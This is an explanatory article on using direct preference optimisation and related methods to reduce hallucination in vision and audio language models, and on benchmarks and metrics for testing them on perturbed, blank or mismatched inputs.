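# Preference training against hallucination in vision and audio language models, and its limits on perturbed inputs

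## Multimodal models, hallucination and preference training

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, sound or video as input. Users can give it a photograph and ask what it shows, or a recording and ask what made the noise. The answers are fluent and often right, but they also contain statements that the input does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Preference training is one way to reduce them. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, mark one answer in each pair as better, and adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The technique comes from work on text-only chatbots, and researchers began applying it to images in 2023. Most of their experiments use open models with roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), so the results may not hold for larger commercial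 systems.

### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The vectors don't have to come from words, so if another component turns a picture into vectors of the right length, the language model can process them alongside the question.

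LLaVA-1.5 does this by adding an image encoder and a projector to a language model. Many experiments on hallucination use it as the base model (the released model to which researchers apply further training). Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from Vicuna, an open language model, and CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 patches (24 × 24), each 14 pixels wide, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. Vicuna needs longer vectors, with 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, so the projector, a small two-layer network, converts the encoder's vectors to that length. The 576 converted vectors then join those of the question in a single sequence.

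Training has two stages. The first adjusts only the projector, using 558,000 captioned images, until the language model can use the projector's output. The second adjusts the projector and the language model together, using 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. For the 13-billion-parameter version, both stages together take about a day on eight graphics processors, which is very little training on images for a network already trained on an enormous amount of text.

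Audio models process sound in a similar way. In *Voxtral* (2025), a speech model, software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. An encoder turns the spectrogram into 50 vectors per second of audio, and an adapter then cuts that number to a quarter, so half a minute of speech takes up 375 places in the sequence. Audio-visual models have an encoder for each kind of input and put video, audio and text vectors into one sequence, often interleaved.

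### Hallucination and misalignment

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as discrepancies between what an image contains and what the model writes about it. The definition can be extended to sound and video by counting any output content that the input does not support. In an example from *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024), a model captioning an image that contained a toaster and no fridge put high probability on the word "fridge" partway through the caption. That is a reasonable guess about a kitchen, but the image does not support it.

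For multimodal models, misalignment in the narrow sense is output that follows the text or another modality instead of the evidence the question is about. (In AI safety more broadly, the word covers any behaviour that departs from what people want.) Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, gave Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio-visual model, a video of a helicopter over a city whose soundtrack contained only a crying baby and a child speaking. Asked to describe the audio, the model mentioned the child but also described a "clear and distinct" helicopter sound. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *AVHBench*, call this video-driven audio hallucination. The helicopter sound is both a hallucination, because it is not in the soundtrack, and a misalignment, because it came from the picture.

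The result held when Selvakumar and colleagues tested 500 clips, half of them with a soundtrack swapped in from elsewhere, and had a language model grade the captions. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% for fidelity to the audio on the matching clips and 23% on the swapped ones. Yet when they decoded the network's internal audio vectors directly into words, the right sounds appeared at a rate of 61.4%. The 23% and 61.4% figures are not fully comparable, since finding the right word somewhere among decoded tokens is easier than writing a correct caption. In a second experiment, blocking the output from using the video vectors in the final layers brought the quality of the audio descriptions back towards its level on matching clips. Both experiments indicate that the encoder delivered the audio information and the network lost it when combining the audio with the video.

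Models can also hallucinate sounds. In *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked models about sounds that would fit the scene but were missing from the recording. For sounds that the camera wearer's own actions would have made, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni answered 27.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 56.2% when the sound was present. For background sounds, it answered 39.5% correctly when the sound was absent and 63.4% when it was present.

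### Why the language prior can win

The fridge came from text rather than from another sense. What a model would answer from the question's wording alone is its language prior, and researchers measure it by removing the image and running the same prompt again. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, used sentences with a gap, such as one about women playing something on a beach. Without the picture, the likely completion is "volleyball". In the picture the women play soccer, while some men play volleyball. Their score for the strength of the prior is

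$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\text{text-only guess})}{P(\text{text-only guess}) + P(\text{correct word})},$$

with both probabilities taken without the image. If the model gave "volleyball" 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1, the score would be 0.86.

Fang and colleagues then looked at cases in which the model kept its wrong guess after seeing the image. Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters still correctly answered 74 to 89% of questions about what the image showed, such as "Are the women playing soccer?" They correctly answered only 16 to 30% of questions about the wrong guess, such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the correct answer is yes to the first kind of question and no to the second, and vision-language models tend to say yes. But in cases where the image did correct the guess, the same models got 53 to 61% of the second kind right, so a tendency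 to say yes cannot fully explain why they recognised soccer but still accepted volleyball.

Several features of vision-language models favour text over images. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) cites the imbalance between a large language model and a comparatively small visual encoder. Attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on earlier ones, also favours text. *Look on Demand* (2026) found that in Qwen3-VL-8B the average raw attention score on text tokens was about 2.5 times that on image tokens, though raw scores are only a rough guide to influence. The image's influence also weakens as the answer grows. Favero and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities with and without the image at each point in a caption. The gap narrowed as the caption went on, and invented objects became more frequent. Some of the narrowing is harmless, because the text alone is sometimes enough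 to predict the next token, as when "peanut bu" becomes "peanut butter".

The most exact account of how the sources combine comes from Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They gave four small open models a question, a text passage and an image, with passage and image supporting different answers, and measured the log-odds between the two answers, that is, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A plain sum predicted the outcome well:

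$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the preference from the question alone, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the shifts that the passage and the image each produce alone, and the two $\beta$s are weights fixed for each model and dataset. The sum accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth.

Text can contribute more to this sum than vision, even in a model that weights vision more heavily. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text evidence only 0.675 times the weight of visual evidence. But the average text evidence was 2.88 times as strong, since a passage states its answer outright while an image needs interpreting, so text contributed about 1.94 times as much as vision (0.675 × 2.88). A poor image widens this gap. Blur, for example, shrinks $e_V$ but leaves the prior and the passage unchanged, so the answer shifts towards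 them even though the weights stay the same. Barua and colleagues varied the evidence but not the prior itself, so the role of $\pi_0$ is less well supported than the rest.

A model's expectation about an answer can come from the image rather than the wording of the question. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of familiar things to change the number of parts, such as giving a rabbit four ears, and asked 16 models to count those parts. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, compared with 97.5% for people on the edited pictures. The models included two commercial systems, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on the edited set. About three quarters of the errors gave the normal count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question had almost no effect, while blurring everything except the counted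 parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Recognising the subject seems to trigger the expectation, so removing the image would not reveal it, and training that only weakens the link between question and answer would probably leave it in place.

Ordinary tests do little to discourage models from relying on language priors instead of the input. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that a large share of answers on twelve visual question-answering benchmarks survived even when the image was severely or totally obscured. Audio models similarly rely on the transcript as a prior and neglect the voice itself.

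### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a model a task, raises the probability of each token in an example answer given the prompt and the tokens before it. It uses only good answers, while a preference pair also includes a bad answer to avoid. For the toaster picture, the preferred response might mention the toaster and the rejected one a fridge, with otherwise identical wording.

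To turn such pairs into a training signal, researchers assume that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

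Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 2, its probability is 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, uses this formula to fit a separate reward model to the pairs. It then trains the language model $\pi$ to earn high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

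$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL term measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference is penalized. The procedure works, but it requires running several networks and constantly sampling new responses, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

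### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the maximisation above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

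The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every response the model could possibly write, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

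and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and let $\rho(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response: the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability leaves the DPO loss for one pair:

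$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

For a multimodal model, the prompt includes the image $m$, so $Z$ becomes $Z(x,m)$. This term still cancels as long as both responses are to the same image and question.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +5 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then about 148 times as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (5 − (−3)) = 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. Each pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.31 for this pair, so training concentrates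 on pairs the model still orders wrongly.

A weakness of the loss is that it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −9 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) often observed this drop in probability when they trained multimodal models with DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on text models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and responding in single-turn dialogue. None of those tasks involves an image, so the tests did not measure whether the model would use one.

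### Variants, adapters and the first multimodal uses

Two later methods don't use the reference model. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a term to the supervised fine-tuning loss to raise the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) trains the model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a set margin.

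Researchers rarely train every parameter, whichever loss they use. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep the original weights frozen and add the product of two thin, trainable matrices to chosen weight matrices. Wang and colleagues used rank 64, at which an adapter for a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix has about 655,000 trainable parameters, compared with 26 million in the matrix itself.

The first multimodal applications appeared within months of the DPO paper. LLaVA-RLHF (2023) still used a reward model and reinforcement learning. HA-DPO (2023) and RLHF-V (2023–24) applied DPO or a close variant to the model's own responses and corrected versions of them. Silkie (2023) gathered 80,000 comparisons among responses from 12 multimodal models. For audio, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024) credits DPO with improving factuality.

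Early results were mixed. In figures that Wang and colleagues compiled, HA-DPO cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions that named absent objects from 53.6% to 39.9%, but the model's error rate on a question-answering test of hallucination rose from 54% to 60%. Researchers first blamed the quality of the preference data. Later work found more specific causes. For example, a model trained with DPO can learn the preferences from the text and ignore the image, and it learns little from preferred answers that it would almost never produce itself.

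## Perturbed inputs and how responses to them are scored

A perturbed input is an image, recording or prompt altered by noise, blur, cropping, masking, removal, replacement or misleading text. Some perturbations happen by accident, as when an upload fails or a phone compresses a photo. Researchers create others to test models. Counting the errors a perturbation causes requires deciding what the right response would have been, which depends on how the change affected the evidence.

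### Four effects on the evidence

A perturbation can preserve the evidence for an answer, destroy it, replace it, or leave it intact and add something false to the prompt. Each effect calls for a different response. One such response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the input does not support one.

| Effect on the evidence | Examples | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves it | Light noise, mild compression | Give the same answer as before |
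| Destroys it | Blank image, silence, heavy noise | Abstain |
| Replaces it | Wrong image, soundtrack from another clip | Flag the mismatch |
| Leaves it intact beside misleading text | A question that assumes an absent object | Reject the premise |

The effect of a perturbation depends on the question as well as the image. A strongly blurred photo may still show whether it is day or night but not what a number plate says, so each question about the photo needs its own label as answerable or unanswerable. A model can flag a mismatch only if another part of the input indicates what the image should show. If the question asks for a dog's breed and the photo shows a bicycle, the model can object, but if the question just asks what the photo shows, the model can only describe the bicycle.

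Cropping is harder to classify. Suppose a photo shows a sign reading BAKERY and a crop cuts off the last two letters. The answer to a question about the sign's colour should stay the same. The number of visible letters drops from six to four, so a model asked to count them is wrong if it repeats the old answer or abstains. If the question is what the sign says, the best response is a partial answer saying that the visible letters are BAKE and the word may continue outside the frame. But if the crop leaves a clean edge, even a careful person might read "bake" without noticing that letters are missing. It seems fair to judge the response by what the altered input supports, even where that differs from the original scene. This standard also fits the definition of hallucination.

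Responses are also hard to score when a blank image is paired with a question that has a predictable answer. A model asked "How many strings does this guitar have?" can guess six, which is probably true of the missing photo. The model should abstain because the blank image provides no evidence for that answer, but a test that scores only accuracy would count the guess as correct.

### Hallu-PI

*Hallu-PI* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for such inputs. It has 1,260 perturbed images of 11 types of object, in seven scenarios. Four scenarios apply standard image corruptions (Gaussian noise, defocus blur, fog and pixelation) at random severity. In the other three, annotators joined four pictures into a grid, cropped pictures of words, or wrote misleading prompts. The 12 models tested, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, are long out of date, so the scores are now mainly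 of historical interest.

For most scenarios, the benchmark pairs a question whose correct answer is yes with one whose correct answer is no, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Ding and colleagues call this score accuracy+. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 43.0% on the original images and between 42.4% and 43.3% on images with noise, blur or fog. Its score fell to 36.8% on pixelated images and to 8.0% on the four-picture grids.

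A grid doesn't remove any evidence, so the right answer about one of its pictures stays the same. But the model now has to find the top-left picture before describing it, and this extra step probably causes part of the drop. Ding and colleagues also tried adding a reminder before the question to concentrate on the image. The reminder raised GPT-4V's accuracy+ on the grids from 34.3% to 46.0%, close to its 47.3% on single pictures, and reduced the share of its descriptions containing a hallucination from 98.3% to 40.0%. Since one instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy, the result suggests that GPT-4V could make out the objects but often described the wrong ones. A training method meant to fix this kind of error should do better than the reminder.

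The reminder did little for cropped words, where models had to count the letters still visible. Cropping raised GPT-4V's hallucination rate from 33.3% to 73.3%, and the reminder lowered it only to 70.0%. Ding and colleagues suggest that models rely on what they know about letters and fail to account for the crop, much as the models in *CounterCount* gave the normal number of ears for an edited rabbit.

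Misleading prompts separated the models most sharply. One example in the benchmark pairs a picture of apples and bananas with the claim "Besides apples and bananas, there are two other types of fruit in the image," and the model has to name the other two. On the paired yes/no questions, misleading wording lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 96.7% to 3.3%, but GPT-4V's only from 96.7% to 90.0%. Most scores for cropping and misleading prompts move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests about 30 items in each set. That is too few to rank models a few points apart, but LLaVA-1.5's 93-point fall is large enough to be clear.

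### When all the sources disagree

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) makes abstention one of the possible answers, whereas Hallu-PI does not measure whether models abstain when they should. It uses 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar, that people can recognise about equally well from a video, a sound or a written passage. Each of its 255 questions requires the model to recognise the subject and then recall a fact about it. The benchmark replaces none, some or all of the three sources with material about other subjects, which gives 2³ = 8 conditions. It has one set of real recordings and one of AI-generated media, for a total of 4,080 items.

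Every question has five options: the right answer for the original subject, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and abstention. Human annotators decided which option the evidence supported in each case. The table gives the annotators' abstention rate and the average accuracy of ten models on the AI-generated set. A model's answer counts as accurate if it matches the annotators' choice.

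| Sources replaced | Annotators abstained | Average model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.0% |
| Video | 0% | 83.9% |
| Audio | 0% | 89.3% |
| Text | 0% | 70.5% |
| Video and audio | 0.4% | 79.6% |
| Video and text | 2.8% | 36.4% |
| Audio and text | 0.4% | 68.7% |
| All three | 97.6% | 52.6% |

The models depended heavily on the text and hardly used the audio. Replacing the audio alone lowered accuracy by less than a point, and when only the audio was still correct, accuracy fell to 36.4%. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the written passages may be richer than the recordings in ways that the recognition test didn't detect, so some of the preference for text may be reasonable.

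The annotators almost never abstained when two sources were replaced, which is puzzling because they had been told to abstain when the evidence was tied. If the video shows a guitar, the soundtrack is thunder and the text describes a dog, nothing in the input establishes which is right. The list of options probably breaks many of these ties, because it always includes the answer for the original subject but often has no match for the replacements, which are drawn at random from the other 26 subjects.

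Without the list of options, flagging the mismatch would be a better response than picking one of the three subjects. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two Qwen models, accuracy with two sources replaced fell from about 66% to about 6%. They conclude that performance had depended on the options. Another possible reason is that many of the questions no longer had a single right answer. The benchmark gives good reason to abstain when all three sources have been replaced, but its targets for two replaced sources may not apply to open-ended questions.

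### Yes/no questions and open descriptions

Researchers who train models against hallucination mostly report results on a handful of older benchmarks, usually with unperturbed images. POPE is the simplest. It asks whether a named object is in the picture, and Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, report its F1 score averaged over three kinds of question. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects actually present to which it says yes):

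$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A model can get a decent F1 score without using the image or audio, just by answering yes to every question. If yes is correct for half the questions, its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 66.7%. On Hallu-PI's cropped images, CogVLM, LLaVA and VisualGLM had exactly the scores that always answering yes would produce, with accuracy of 50.0%, F1 of 66.7% and accuracy+ of zero.

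The same habit of saying yes can distort the results of false-premise tests. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) asked two models whether an object was absent from a picture that showed it, so the right answer was no. On one set of photographs, SmolVLM2-500M, a very small model, said yes every time, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 14% of the time. A model that agrees with everything would also say yes every time, so the result doesn't show that the small model had missed the objects.

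CHAIR measures what a model volunteers when it describes a picture. Let $R$ be the set of objects the description names and $A$ the set that annotators listed for the image. Then

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|},$$

which is the share of named objects that are not on the list. A second version counts the share of whole descriptions with at least one such object.

AMBER combines open descriptions with yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and their relations. It scores the descriptions with CHAIR and three other metrics. Coverage, $|R \cap A| / |A|$, is the share of listed objects that the description mentions. Hal is the share of descriptions containing at least one hallucinated object. Cog is the share of named objects that appear on a separate list of likely human-like mistakes.

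For an example kitchen photo, the annotators listed a toaster, kettle, mug, sink and window, and named a fridge and an oven as likely mistakes. One description mentions the toaster, kettle, mug and sink, and adds a fridge. Another mentions only the toaster and kettle.

| Score | Longer description | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR (lower is better) | 1/5 = 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| Coverage (higher is better) | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
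| Contains a hallucination (Hal) | Yes | No |
| Cog (lower is better) | 1/5 = 20% | 0/2 = 0% |

These scores depend on how complete the annotators' lists are. Qiu and colleagues report a CHAIR score of 7.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, while Ding and colleagues report 68.9% for the model of the same name and size on Hallu-PI's unperturbed images. Hallu-PI's lists are probably much shorter, so real objects missing from them count as hallucinations. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only within a benchmark.

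MMHal-Bench uses eight types of free-form question covering 12 object topics. GPT-4 grades the answers, and researchers report the average score and the share of answers that contain a hallucination. HallusionBench, as Erol describes it, uses adversarial visual illusions to separate errors caused by the language prior from perception errors.

The same training run can raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. After ordinary DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 rose from 74.7% to 83.9% on AMBER's yes/no questions but fell from 85.8% to 84.3% on POPE. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

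### How saying less lowers the hallucination rate

If each object a model names has a 7.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a description that names six objects will contain at least one error 37% of the time (1 − 0.925⁶). Naming only three objects lowers this to 21%, even though the model is no better at recognising them.

Something close to this seems to have happened with the early method HA-DPO. In the AMBER figures that Qiu and colleagues list, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal from 36.4% to 19.7%, which looks like a large improvement. But CHAIR moved only from 7.8% to 7.2%, and coverage fell from 51.0% to 33.6%. The objects it named were about as reliable as before, and it named fewer of them. (Qiu and colleagues list these results for reference only, since the set-ups differ from their own.)

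Hal can also get worse because a model describes more of each picture and so has more chances to make a mistake. When Qiu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary DPO, coverage rose from 52.4% to 61.9% and Hal rose from 33.9% to 45.7%, even though CHAIR improved slightly, from 7.1% to 6.6%. Whether that counts as progress depends on the use. It may be acceptable to someone who wants a full inventory of the picture, but not to someone who needs every sentence to be true.

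A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so any score that rewards abstention also needs a count of false abstentions, the cases where the model declined even though the input supported an answer.

### Model judges

Word lists work for objects but not for open answers, so many benchmarks use another language model as a judge. Erol, for example, had GPT-4o sort errors into types using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. Such a judge can catch contradictions with the reference, but it can't check details the reference doesn't mention, such as an answer's claim that a mug is chipped.

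Agreement figures need some care as well. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which concerns conversations rather than images, a model judge matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases. Two judges would sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa was 0.667, which implies a chance agreement of 50%. The human annotators of the Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark agreed more often, in 94.8% of cases on the real recordings, yet their kappa was lower, at 0.625. Nearly all their labels were of one kind, so chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement.

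Agreement between two model judges is even weaker evidence. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict on 96.6% of the open-ended answers in that benchmark, but both come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. When comparing a model before and after training, the most worrying judging errors depend on the style of the answer. If a judge is harsher on long answers, a method that only shortens them will appear to reduce hallucination.

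### Average accuracy and consistency

When a perturbation preserves the evidence, the model should give the same answer, and average accuracy is a poor measure of whether it does. For example, a model could get 80 of 100 questions right on clean images and 80 right on blurred ones. It could miss the same 20 questions both times, or it could miss a different 20 on the blurred images, in which case only 60 answers would be right both times and 40 would change between right and wrong.

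Comparing answers question by question avoids this. Erol took 100 images that both of his models had handled correctly, applied a mild Gaussian blur and asked again. Each model lost three points. Because all the original answers were correct, the test catches every answer that blur makes wrong, but it can't show whether blur ever makes a wrong answer right. Testing only one mild setting also provides little evidence about heavier blur.

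The strongest recent evidence on consistency comes from easy questions on text and images that were not deliberately degraded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam, and grouped them into families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

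Small error rates compound quickly when every attempt must succeed. Four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only 88.5% of the time. Users who ask similar questions every day experience this compounded rate, which was far worse for weaker models. Across the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

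Some benchmarks use the opposite rule. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, counts a question as solved if any of three tries is right. A model with a 50% chance on every try would score 87.5% under that rule, and 12.5% if all three tries had to be right. The lenient rule is useful for finding out what a model can do at all, but the strict rule is better suited to measuring robustness to perturbations.

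### Right answers without the image

A model that ignores the image altogether will be perfectly consistent under blur, and it may still score well. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading commercial models of 2025 on six image and video benchmarks, then asked the same questions with the images removed. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of their original accuracy. For individual benchmarks the figure ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical ones at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues call this ratio the mirage score. (Their mirage rate is a different measure, of how often a model describes an image that nobody gave it.)

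The ratio overstates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions that Asadi and colleagues describe as having four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, a mirage score of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from blind guessing leaves 51.0 and 22.9 points, a ratio of 45%. GPT-5.1 therefore kept a little under half of its above-chance performance without images. That is still high for a benchmark whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

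Their most striking result came from a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the multimodal models they compared it with and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Since it had no X-rays to learn from, it must have learned regularities in how the questions and answer options were written.

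Benchmark designers often look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess, but this check misses many of them. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess than when it received the bare question as if the image were there. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works in two modes, though they haven't identified the mechanism.

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Applied to GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, it removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. Some of the removed questions were surely sound, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time. The filter also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer.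 On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from blind guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

Before testing any model, *HumanSightBench* checks each question without its image and rewrites or drops those that can be answered from the text alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead compares a model's answers to each question with and without the image, as a proxy for whether the model used the image. The comparison is only a proxy because a model may use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it. A stricter test alters the image so that the right answer changes, as Alzahrani and colleagues did with images of four-eared rabbits. A model that answers from the text alone gives the same answer to both versions, so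 at least one answer must be wrong.

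## Making the preference depend on the image

Preference data, like some benchmarks, can have the flaw that models can succeed on it without seeing the images. If the wording of two answers is enough to show which is better, a model can learn to prefer that wording without learning anything about images. To test for this, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, once with the images and once without them. The two versions did about equally well on MMHal-Bench, with the one trained without images slightly ahead if anything.

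Wang and colleagues use the term "unconditional preference" for cases where the model learns to favour one answer whatever the image shows. They wanted the model to learn a conditional preference, which holds only given the actual image, so no model could learn it from text alone.

### What DPO can learn from text alone

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference for answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ into a part that it would have without the image and a part that the image adds:

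$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,m)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\Delta_m}_{\text{image part}}.$$

DPO acts only on the sum of the text part and the image part. For the kitchen photo with a toaster and no fridge, the text part might be −1, because the question alone makes the fridge answer more likely, and the image part might be +0.5. Training can bring the sum to 3.5 by raising the text part to 3 and leaving the image part unchanged. The model then prefers the toaster answer, but it would prefer it almost as strongly without the photo.

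The no-image experiment is only a rough test of whether this happens, because DPO improved Bunny's average score little even with the pictures, from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of zero to six. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, measured the preference more directly by comparing the normalised log-probabilities of accurate and hallucinated answers before and after DPO. Training widened the gap by 0.44 when the model had the image and by 0.53 when it had only the text, as would be expected if the preference did not depend on the image.

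### The three terms of mDPO

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. Let $\rho(y \mid m)$ be the log-ratio of response $y$, as in the DPO loss, when the model has image $m$. The first new term compares the preferred response under the original image $m$ and an altered image $m'$ that supports it less well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w \mid m) - \rho(y_w \mid m')]\big).$$

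The question and the response are the same on both sides, so only the image can make a difference.

Suppose that neither the model in training nor the reference model uses the image. In the earlier worked example, DPO raised the preferred answer's log-ratio to +5, and the DPO loss fell to 0.37. If both models ignore the image, the log-ratio is also +5 with the altered image. The margin is then 0.1 × (5 − 5) = 0, and the conditional loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Raising the log-ratio to 50 wouldn't lower this loss, because it would rise with both images. The loss falls only when the log-ratio is higher with the original image than with the altered one. If it were still +5 with the original image but −3 with the altered one, for example, the conditional loss would be 0.37.

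A conditional loss of ln 2 doesn't prove that a model ignores the image, though, because every run starts at that value. A model that already uses images well also stays at ln 2 unless training makes it more sensitive to them.

The other new term is an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w \mid m) - \delta\big), \qquad \delta = 0 \text{ by default}.$$

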